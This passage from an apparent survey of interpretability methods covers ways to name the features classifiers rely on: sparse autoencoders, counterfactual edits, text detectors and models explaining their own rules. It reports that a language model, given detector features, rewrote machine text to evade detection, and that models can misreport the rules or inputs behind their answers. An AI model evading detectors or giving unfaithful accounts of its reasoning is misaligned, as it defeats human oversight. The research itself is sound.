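Grooming explains 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions, or about 4% after correcting for the unreliable ratings. Together with all the familiar features, it explains 23.6%. Heaviness must account for some of the rest, since Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the two new features explain far more than everything else on the list except gender. Most of the variation probably still has no name, though some of it comes from the network's mistakes rather than from hidden features.

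The names look better as predictors of the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the worst-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the gap for heaviness was 7 points. The last row of the table is an estimate based on these gaps, assuming the two ratings are unrelated and follow bell curves.

| What the prediction uses | AUC | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
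| Face network | 0.625 | 100% |
| Gender, age and race | 0.560 | 48% |
| Four rated impressions | 0.549 | 39% |
| All of these familiar features and skin tone | 0.586 | 69% |
| Grooming and heaviness | about 0.555 | about 44% |

On this estimate, two phrases recover a little less than half of the network's performance above chance, or only about a fifth when performance is measured by variance explained. The estimate doesn't show that the network gets its performance from these features. Grooming is more closely related to the judges' decisions than its weak link with the network's predictions would imply, so the raters probably noticed aspects of grooming that the network missed.

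### Does the edit show the classifier or the generator?

Ludwig and Mullainathan's edits, like StylEx's, depend on what a generator has learned to draw. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods use one black box to explain another. For example, if tidy hair usually accompanies a clean collar in the training pictures, a generator may change both. People might then name the hair when the classifier was responding to the collar. StylEx's penalty for changing the classifier's answer doesn't rule this out, because the generator could avoid the penalty with a pattern too faint to see.

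Checking a name against real photographs removes part of the problem, because real photographs contain nothing that the generator added. Ludwig and Mullainathan's raters checked grooming this way. But hair and collars may also vary together in real photographs.

Kelly and colleagues edit images without a generator. To change a classifier's answer for a brain scan from healthy to diseased, their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased. By covering parts of that scan, it has worked out a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the answer "tumour". It then marks a small rectangle in the corresponding part of the healthy scan and moves the pixels inside it, step by step, towards the values in that set. If the answer doesn't change before the scan has been altered too much, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the answer changes, the program smooths the rectangle's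 edges.

They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin that existing classifiers had judged free of disease. They report that its edits changed the classifiers' predictions and stayed closer to the original pictures than generators' edits did. The edits have biases of their own, because their position and pixel values come from a single neighbouring scan and their shape starts as a rectangle.

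The method is better suited to auditing a classifier than to helping people name a feature. Kelly and colleagues do not require the altered patch to look like a tumour, and a patch that no doctor would mistake for one can reveal a weakness in the classifier. But a viewer may be able to say little except that some pixels in one place have changed brightness. Restricting the generator to plausible pictures can mislead people, but it also gives them something recognisable to describe.

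Researchers can test a name directly by making the named change without the original generator. They could photograph the same people with and without glasses, or redraw only the eyeliner in a picture, and see whether the classifier's output changes. A language model that reads images could also propose a name by comparing the original and edited pictures, and a separate editing program could then make the named change in new pictures. If the classifier's output stayed the same, the name would probably describe something that the original generator had changed alongside the feature the classifier uses.

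## Can the features inside a network be named one by one?

People who look at an edited image still have to find a word for what changed. Researchers can also look inside the network, list the features it computes and try to name each one. If every feature had an accurate name, a classifier's decision could be written as a list of named properties, each with a weight.

Early attempts named single units. *Network Dissection*, from 2017, matches them to objects and materials that people have outlined and labelled, much as NeSyFOLD does. ACE, from 2019, doesn't need labelled outlines. It cuts pictures of one class into patches, groups the patches that produce similar activity in the network, and measures how much each group affects the class score. A person then looks at a group and names it, for example "wheels" for a group of patches from pictures of cars.

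For units that respond to several unrelated things, the most common remedy is now the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained on the internal activity of another network. Suppose that a layer's activity on one input is a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list, z, in which only a few entries are above zero. Each entry is a feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from z, and the result is x̂. In one common version, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, training minimises

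L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training favours a short explanation. Another version drops the second term and keeps only the K largest activations.

Suppose a layer has two units. Texts about dogs push its activity in the direction (1, 0), texts about France in the direction (0, 1), and texts about tax in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Unit 1 is active for both dogs and tax, so neither word describes it. An autoencoder can have three features for these two units, one for each subject. If the activity on a new text is (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild it exactly as 3 × dogs + 4 × France or as 5 × tax. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours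 "tax" even if the text is about dogs in France.

The method assumes that a single text or picture contains only a few of the many concepts in the collection. That is reasonable for the topics of a text, but it fits less well with a classifier that adds up thousands of weak cues on every input.

### Wording a feature and testing the words

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to name them. A language model reads ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, chosen at random, and writes a label for what the activating phrases share, such as "mentions of dogs". The autoencoder used in the paper has 65,536 features, too many for people to name by hand.

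To test a label, researchers give a language model the label and some new texts, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. This is close to the definition of a human-statable feature, with a language model in place of the second person. The result depends on which texts the test includes. Suppose a feature is strongly active on texts about poodles and terriers, and weakly active on texts about cats and hamsters. The strongest examples suggest the label "dogs". If the test compares only those examples with unrelated texts, the label gets a perfect score, even though it misses the weaker activity on cats and hamsters.

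In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by sorting texts into bands according to how active the feature is, from inactive to most active. A language model writes a description of up to 20 words from ten documents, then uses it to guess the band of each of 50 documents. The description's score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands, where 1 is a perfect match.

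A label can score well and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label "the word Tom" gets a perfect score, even though it would be wrong for text where "Tom" appears without "Hello". In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn some descriptions into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

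Another approach is to test a feature's label on new texts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a program that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revises the label based on the results. One feature was originally labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it mainly activated on informal French. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" scored about equally well, and the program flagged the feature as having no single meaning.

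Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label came out best for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four revised labels competed with one original. With four revisions, a revised label would come out best 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. The percentages therefore don't show that revision usually improves a label, although it can correct a serious mistake, as in the French example.

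The labels supplied with ready-made autoencoders are also usually poor for data unlike the autoencoder's training data, according to Carlson (2025) in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*. Carlson's method generates new labels from the texts under study and tests them on texts set aside for the purpose.

### From features to hypotheses

Once features have names, researchers can look for the ones that go with a particular outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, call their method for this HypotheSAEs. It works as follows:

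1. An existing network turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder turns these into features.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the features. It penalises large weights, so most weights become zero and only the most useful features remain.
3. A language model words each remaining feature from texts that activate it and texts that don't.

Each wording is a hypothesis that can be tested on texts held back from the earlier steps. A language model marks which texts fit the wording, and a statistical test then checks whether the marks predict the outcome. Neither step uses the feature's activations.

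For news headlines, the method suggested that those mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement and those asking the reader a direct question get less. In speeches to the US Congress, it linked discussing illegal immigration to Republican speakers and criticising tax breaks for the wealthy to Democrats. Across these two tasks and a collection of restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, although a significant hypothesis may still predict very little. The three competing methods each produced at most 24 significant hypotheses.

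Movva and colleagues also worked out how much predictive power a feature can lose when someone puts it into words. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that fit the description and texts that don't. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the description).

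Suppose 70% of readers click when a feature is active and 40% when it isn't, so S(Z) is 0.30. The feature is active in 5% of texts, and its description has a precision of 90% and a recall of 85%. Then δ is 0.15 / 0.95, or 0.16, and the description must separate the outcomes by at least 0.14. With a recall of 60%, δ rises to 0.42 and the formula no longer guarantees any separation, though the description may still separate the outcomes.

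HypotheSAEs analyzes input statistics, but instead of pixels it counts features that a language model can describe in words. Jiang and colleagues similarly count how often each feature occurs in a collection, a first-order statistic, and how often two features occur together, a second-order one. To test the pair counts, they added ten artificial texts with unusual combinations of features, such as Croatian text with many emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The pair counts recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. The autoencoder makes these counts possible because a network has already completed the difficult step of turning words into features.

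Peng and colleagues suggest also using these features to study a particular classifier instead of the classes, by treating the classifier's answers as the outcome. The result would describe when the classifier gives each answer, but the features found this way could still be merely correlated with the ones the classifier uses.

### Controlling for what is already known

Some confounds are predictable. For example, speeches about national parks may seem typical of one party only because its members represent more of the states with public land. Suppose there are 100 speeches from each party, and 80 of the Republican ones and 20 of the Democratic ones come from western states. If 40% of western speeches and 5% of other speeches mention parks, regardless of party, then 33 Republican speeches and 12 Democratic ones mention them, even though the parties don't differ within either region.

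*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to deal with this. The researcher names a property to control for, such as region. Before selecting features, the program subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, so that only differences within groups remain. It also gives small groups more weight so that large ones don't dominate.

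They tested the method on collections of bill summaries with planted differences. A language model scored each result as 1 if it matched a planted difference, 0.5 if related and 0 if not. When the relevant subjects were rarest, the new method averaged 0.73, while the original selection method averaged 0.39, barely above the 0.35 from dividing texts at random. Subtracting averages doesn't help if a difference points in opposite directions in different groups. In one such case, a variant that estimates a separate effect for each group raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60.

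The evidence from real data is more limited. Four researchers rated hypotheses about congressional speeches or mathematics lessons on a scale from 1 to 5. Hypotheses that only the new method found averaged 3.10, and those that only the old one found averaged 2.50, but there were just five of each. The new method also can't control for a confound nobody has thought of.

The risk of chance findings is also larger than with the 39 retinal measurements. Carlson's example has about 10,000 features. If none of them really differed, testing each at a 5% threshold would still produce about 500 false findings. His method limits the chance of making more than a chosen number of false findings.

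### A text detector built from named features

Dugan and colleagues rebuilt a detector of machine-written text from its named features. Schools and publishers use such detectors to make decisions about people, but the strongest ones are neural networks whose output includes no explanation. The researchers trained the original detector from Gemma 2, an open language model, on texts by people and by 41 language models. They then trained sparse autoencoders on its activity at four layers, described each feature, and discarded those whose descriptions scored 0.7 or less. A logistic regression made the final decision from the remaining features.

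They also built a version from the original language model, which had not been trained to detect machine-written text. The last row of the table shows a regression on more than 930 counts of punctuation, grammar and common words. All values are AUCs.

| Detector | Test texts like the training texts | COLING test collection | RAID test collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opaque detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
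| Named features of that detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Named features of the original language model | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Counts of grammar and common words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

A regression on the opaque detector's named features recovers 99% of the detector's above-chance AUC on familiar texts, 91% on the COLING test collection and 96% on RAID. These shares are far higher than those for the rules and descriptions in earlier sections, but the task is easier because the regression receives each feature's exact activation from the network. A person with only the descriptions would have to judge which features each text has, and nobody tested how well people or language models could classify texts that way. The AUCs also don't measure the regression's fidelity to the detector.

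Many of the descriptions are specific enough to apply. The clearest come from detectors of machine-written peer reviews, the assessments that scientists normally write of one another's papers. The table gives the number of reviews that activated each feature.

| Description (shortened) | Human reviews | Machine reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colon after a bold section heading | 11 | 54,293 |
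| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| "See" used to point the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

Most of these features are single words or marks, which already have names. They are also easy to find without an autoencoder. On these reviews, counts of grammar and common words reached a rounded AUC of 1.00, as did the neural detector. Dugan and colleagues suspect that confounds make the task artificially easy. They leave it to the detector's owner to decide whether a formatting habit is a fair cue. Double colons are a useful sign if a language model uses them everywhere, but a writer can remove them in seconds.

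On the general collection, the features found in the original language model were less reassuring. Some of the strongest responded to web-page code and software licences, which suggests that the detector was partly recognising the type of document.

To test the descriptions, the researchers gave another language model a text and the description of one feature, and asked it to rewrite the text without that feature. Edited images need the same kind of test, because the editing program works from the words alone. For the opaque detector's named features, the rank correlation between the effect of the rewriting and the feature's calculated importance was 0.80 for peer reviews and 0.62 for general texts. In general texts, the rewriting changed the targeted feature by 0.63 on a standardised scale, but it also changed the others by 0.27.

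In another test, a language model tried to make 2,500 machine-written texts from each collection pass as human. General instructions to sound human changed the detectors' answers for at most 8.7% of the texts. When the model received a list of the active features and revised each text three times, it succeeded with 60% to 100% of them, depending on the detector and the collection. The descriptions therefore identify properties that these rebuilt detectors depend on. The tests are weaker evidence about the opaque detector, because the new regression can weight the same features differently.

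### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026 Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining the inside of models, used named features to suggest a new medical measurement. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is about Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and its *methylation*, chemical tags that affect how genes work. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Its training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

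Simple models could predict both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' activity. To find out which one the diagnosis depends on, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to estimate each feature's contribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

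The researchers then built a rule from DNA fragment lengths, without using Pleiades. They took seven measures, such as the median length and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeated the selection on 100 resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 candidates chosen at least 90 times. They combined these 11 in a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a second cohort. They did the same with measures of methylation and of the cell types the DNA came from.

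| Measures in the rule | AUC in the second cohort | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The fragment-length rule is explicit, and a laboratory could apply it without the neural network. But 25 people are too few to establish how well it works, and the intervals overlap so much that its lead over the methylation rule is uncertain. Goodfire describes the full model's performance as comparable to that of leading protein tests but doesn't state its AUC, so readers can't calculate how much of that performance the rule recovers.

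Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could be a confound rather than a sign of the disease. For instance, if patients' and controls' blood samples were handled differently, a model could learn that difference. The second cohort differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample collection, so a result that holds there is some evidence against a quirk of the first. The combined rule had an AUC of only 0.51 for Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the rule may be specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the rule doesn't transfer to that set of samples. The company used its own platform for the study and has an interest in showing that such tools lead to discoveries. It says tests on larger cohorts are under way.

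### Rules for features of tabular data

Fragment length was easy to name because researchers could compare the nine features with something they already measured. When the data is a table, a program can search for such matches. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains an ordinary network on a table, uses a sparse autoencoder to turn its last hidden layer into new features, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of them. For each feature, the program collects the rows that activate it strongly and searches for a short rule that matches many of those rows and no others. In a table of US adults, where the network predicts income, one feature's rule is "not married, fewer than 13 on the education scale, and capital gains of at most 8,028".

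XNNTab does about as well as the network it starts from. In recognising the phases of a gesture, it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.634, compared with 0.632 for the ordinary network and 0.448 for a decision tree. In classifying types of forest cover, the three scored 0.878, 0.870 and 0.844 respectively, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.942.

The predictions behind these scores come from the features' activations, so the scores don't measure how well the written rules work. Replacing the activations with the rules would probably lower accuracy, as reducing units to on or off did in NeSyFOLD. The rule about unmarried adults covers 76% of the rows that strongly activate its feature, but others cover far less. For example, "Female, aged 18 or under, and working at most 24 hours a week" covers 24%. Some features contribute to the prediction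 even though the program finds no rule for them.

The rules average between two and three conditions, so each is easy to read. But explaining one decision requires a rule for every active feature, which means about three rules for spam and 115 for forest cover.

### Finding concepts and using them

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large comparisons, including two from 2025 that Peng and colleagues describe. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's activity directly. In Wu and colleagues' test of 500 concepts, simple methods beat the autoencoder both at detecting a concept and at making a model write about it. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give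 sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that all these tasks start with a known concept. If a researcher already wants to detect dogs, labelled examples are enough to train a detector. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it supplies a list of candidates. An unreliable feature also does less harm in a search. Once it has suggested a hypothesis such as "mentions surprise", researchers can check headlines for surprise directly and ignore the feature, whereas a detector that relies on the feature repeats its mistakes.

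The argument fits the evidence here fairly well, although Peng and Movva also developed HypotheSAEs and so have a stake in it. The Alzheimer's study used the autoencoder only to choose what to measure. In the text-detection study, features of the original language model outperformed the opaque detector on unfamiliar texts, but this is not clear evidence against the argument, because the underlying models differed as well as the features. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers built on autoencoder features matched, but did not beat, those built on the same model's raw activity.

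In this argument, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher doesn't yet know that it answers the question, though it may be a familiar concept such as surprise. Searching for such concepts helps less with a feature that has no ordinary word, for which Hewitt and colleagues would coin a new one. Explaining a classifier also takes both discovery and testing, because researchers have to find a candidate feature before they can test whether the classifier uses it.

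### What the features leave out

Peng and colleagues suggest that autoencoders do worse at detecting known concepts because the rebuilt activity contains less information than the original. If x is the original activity and x̂ is the rebuilt activity, the unexplained share is the variance of the error, x − x̂, divided by the variance of x. This share depends on the model, the layer, the number of features and how many can be active at once. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in three open language models.

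The error is partly predictable, so it is not purely random noise. A linear formula applied to the original activity could predict between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was more predictable, at 70% to 95% in most layers. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same words in the same passages as smaller ones.

Adding features to an autoencoder reduces its error, but the error levels off above zero. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear formula could predict stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part, they got less interpretable features than from the predictable part. They suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder could still learn. Both parts made the language models' predictions worse, roughly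 in proportion to the size of the error.

The missing activity may matter little for a particular classifier. With 5% false alarms on familiar texts, Dugan and colleagues' opaque detector missed 1.1% of machine-written texts, the regression on all the autoencoder features missed 1.9%, and the one on well-described features missed 3.3%. On the COLING test collection, the opaque detector missed 46.8%, the regression on all the features missed 52.2%, and the one on well-described features missed 50.9%, so keeping the poorly described features did not help there.

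## Can a model state the rule it uses?

People or models wrote the labels in the previous section by looking at a feature's activity from outside. A language model that sorts texts or pictures can also answer questions, so researchers can ask it how it decides. The answer is usually fluent and in ordinary words, but for most classifiers nobody knows the true rule to compare it with.

### Rules that the researchers chose

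In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the rules themselves. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of rule for labelling strings of five words or digits as true or false, such as "contains a digit" or "the words are in alphabetical order". A model reads 32 or 64 labelled strings and labels a new one. In separate tasks, it reads labelled strings and either states the rule in its own words or chooses between two statements. A person can work out each rule from 16 examples.

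Correct labels on ordinary strings don't show which rule a model follows. If "dog" appears only in lower case, a rule that accepts "DOG" gives the same labels as one that rejects it. The researchers therefore altered strings in 15 ways, for example by changing capitals, misspelling or translating words, or inserting spaces and formatting marks. If a model also labels the altered strings correctly, it follows the intended rule closely, although it could still have an exception for a word the test leaves out.

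GPT-4 scored the free-form statements by comparing them with the true rule. Its verdicts on 78 test statements matched a person's about 95% of the time. A statement of a different rule also counted as correct if it described the model's behaviour on both ordinary and altered strings.

| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, altered strings | Choice of two statements | Statement in own words |
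| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curie (13 billion parameters) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

Each row averages results over the three rules that the model applied best, so the rules are not the same for every model. GPT-3 applied its rules almost as well as GPT-4 but could rarely state them. Sherburn and colleagues finished most of this work by June 2023, so the figures show how the ability first appeared, not what current models can do.

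They also trained GPT-3 until it applied ten of the rules with over 90% accuracy on both ordinary and altered strings. When they asked it to state these rules, it never gave a correct answer. They then trained it on 500 correct statements of other rules, but it still failed completely on seven of the ten, and its accuracy passed 15% on only one. Its statements often named the right word but the wrong condition. When the rule was that the string contained "broke", it answered that "broke" was in the fourth position and had no capital letter.

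Choosing between two statements was easier. GPT-3's accuracy across the ten rules averaged 54% before training on this task and 79% afterwards. But before training, it chose correctly only 17% and 8% of the time for the two rules that contain "not", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may choose the statement that looks more like the strings, whatever rule it uses to label them.

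However, GPT-3 may not have followed the intended rules exactly. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of its training, its accuracy on that kind exceeded 90% for only three of the ten rules when the alteration was formatting marks, and only six when it was inserted spaces. GPT-3 may therefore have failed to state the intended rule partly because the rule it had learned included exceptions.

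### Reporting a rule or guessing it

GPT-4 could have succeeded without knowing how it had labelled the strings. The labelled examples were in the prompt, so it could have worked out a rule from them when asked for one. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a true report of the rule GPT-4 used. A high score is necessary for faithful self-explanation but not sufficient.

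One way to test whether a model is reporting its own rule or guessing from the examples is to use examples that fit more than one rule. Suppose every "true" string starts with "river" and contains a digit, while no "false" string does either. Researchers can then test the model on strings with only one of these properties. If it labels "river stone lamp coat bird" true and "stone lamp 4 coat bird" false, it is using the first word. A model that reports its own rule should then name the first word, while one that guesses from the examples could name the digit instead.

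This test isn't conclusive, because the same bias could lead a model both to use the first word and to guess that it does. If a second model is given the same examples and describes the first model's behaviour equally well, the first model's account is no evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

In a stricter test, researchers put the information into the network by training the model or changing its internal activity. They keep it out of the prompt, so the model can't guess the answer from examples there.

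### Explanations from image classifiers

A model can also classify correctly but give a false explanation. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identified a flower's species but misreported the number of petals in the picture.

The study tested four models that read both images and text. Each model saw one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes, then classified a new picture. The pictures showed everyday objects, textures, flowers or pets. The five conditions demanded increasingly formal explanations. In the fifth, the model had to define the classes in description logic, a formal language that a computer can check. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

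| Required output | All four models | Qwen3 VL 8B | Average of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class only | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| Class and a short explanation | 93.6% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Class and a list of visible features | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Class, features and if–then rules | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Class and description logic | 90.1% | 83.0% | 92.5% |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining and deciding together is harder than deciding alone. Average accuracy fell at every step, but most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B. The other three models lost less than one point on average between the first condition and the last, and one of them, LLaMA 4 Scout, did slightly better with description logic than with no explanation. These results are stronger evidence that one small model does poorly with a formal language than that explanations in general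 reduce accuracy.

Another language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. For logical coherence, short explanations averaged 4.84 and those written in description logic averaged 2.97. Accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.21 to 0.35, with the rating for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others. This doesn't show that the classifiers used those features. The judge saw the picture and the chosen class, and if the class was wrong, there were probably few distinguishing features to name. An explanation could get the top rating for describing the picture well even if the classifier had relied on something else. A more direct test would be to edit the named feature and check whether the chosen class changes.

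### What a network can put into words

A model's account of itself can include only what the network can put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this limit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model keeps a list of numbers for every token of text, and each layer updates it. The team's *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to this list affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

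J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts final activity into word scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The *J-space* is the part of the activity that can be written as a combination of a few of these directions.

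In one experiment, researchers told a model to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "Soccer" was active just before the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also split the activity for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped concepts using this part alone, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they used the remainder at the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials, and it never happened when they also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space. So a small part of the activity determines most of what the model can report about a concept.

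A model can also misreport a property of its input while still using that property correctly, because the report and the behaviour can depend on different internal activity. The researchers gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

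A model can use information that doesn't appear in the J-space. When one model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines. A feature's absence from the J-space during a decision therefore doesn't mean that the model can never report it.

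Some classification seems to need little of the J-space. When the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token across a range of layers, the model remained about as good at judging whether a text was positive or negative and whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable. Its performance on questions that needed an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does. But the researchers did not remove words among the model's ten most likely next outputs. This may have spared the class label itself, so the test mainly concerns the steps before the answer.

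These results suggest that a language model can classify using features that it doesn't use in its explanation, but they don't establish how many of those features can't be put into words. The lens identifies single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that takes a sentence to express may not be recognisable. Variance is also a poor measure of how many features are reportable, because a weak signal can affect an answer more than a strong one.

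### Training a new word

If a model has a concept but no word for it, researchers can add one. Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed a separate word for the "sentiment neuron", also showed how to train such words. A language model stores every word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They add a word w with a new embedding E_w and use it in prompts. Each prompt x comes with a preferred response y_c, which has the property the word should stand for, and a rejected response y_r, which lacks it. Training looks for the embedding that minimises

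average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response. Only E_w changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

In one example, a Gemma model was asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It never met these limits on the test questions when the requests used the word "ensure", but it met them much more often when a new word replaced "ensure".

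In the diversity example, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or 69%, chance of including the right number. But Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. A word trained to produce varied responses greatly improved Gemma's chances.

People already knew what they wanted these two words to mean. Hewitt and colleagues introduced a third word to capture which answers Gemma itself rates as good. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. One of the "good" answers was effusive and richly worded, and one of the opposite kind was a refusal. But to learn what the word means,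 a person still has to read such answers and describe the pattern.

### Asking the model for a definition

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven properties of answers, using 2,100 examples for each, and asked the model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, what the words meant. The training data contained no definitions. This is a stricter test than ArticulateRules because the questions included no examples of the property from which the model could infer the meaning.

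To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word. They measured how far the definition moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. A score of 100% means it moved the model all the way.

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's definition | Best one-word synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
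| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked almost as well as the words, but they did badly for frequent use of "like", which is perhaps the easiest property for a person to state and check. The model had learned this property but couldn't define it well, so a model can fail to give a short description of a property even when one exists.

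A definition can also score well without being accurate. For the word that produced wrong answers, one of the model's definitions mentioned truncated sentences, missing words and random characters. A reader of that definition would expect gibberish rather than a clear answer containing a false fact. Definitions of this word may still have scored well because incoherent answers also count as wrong.

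The clearest mismatch between people and models came from the word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of this word, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they work on models but make no sense to people.

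### Does having a word make a feature statable?

To test whether a new word lets people state a feature, researchers could give them the word's definition and ask them to pick out the answers written with the word. A model responding to the word, or to its definition in a prompt, doesn't show that people can state the feature.

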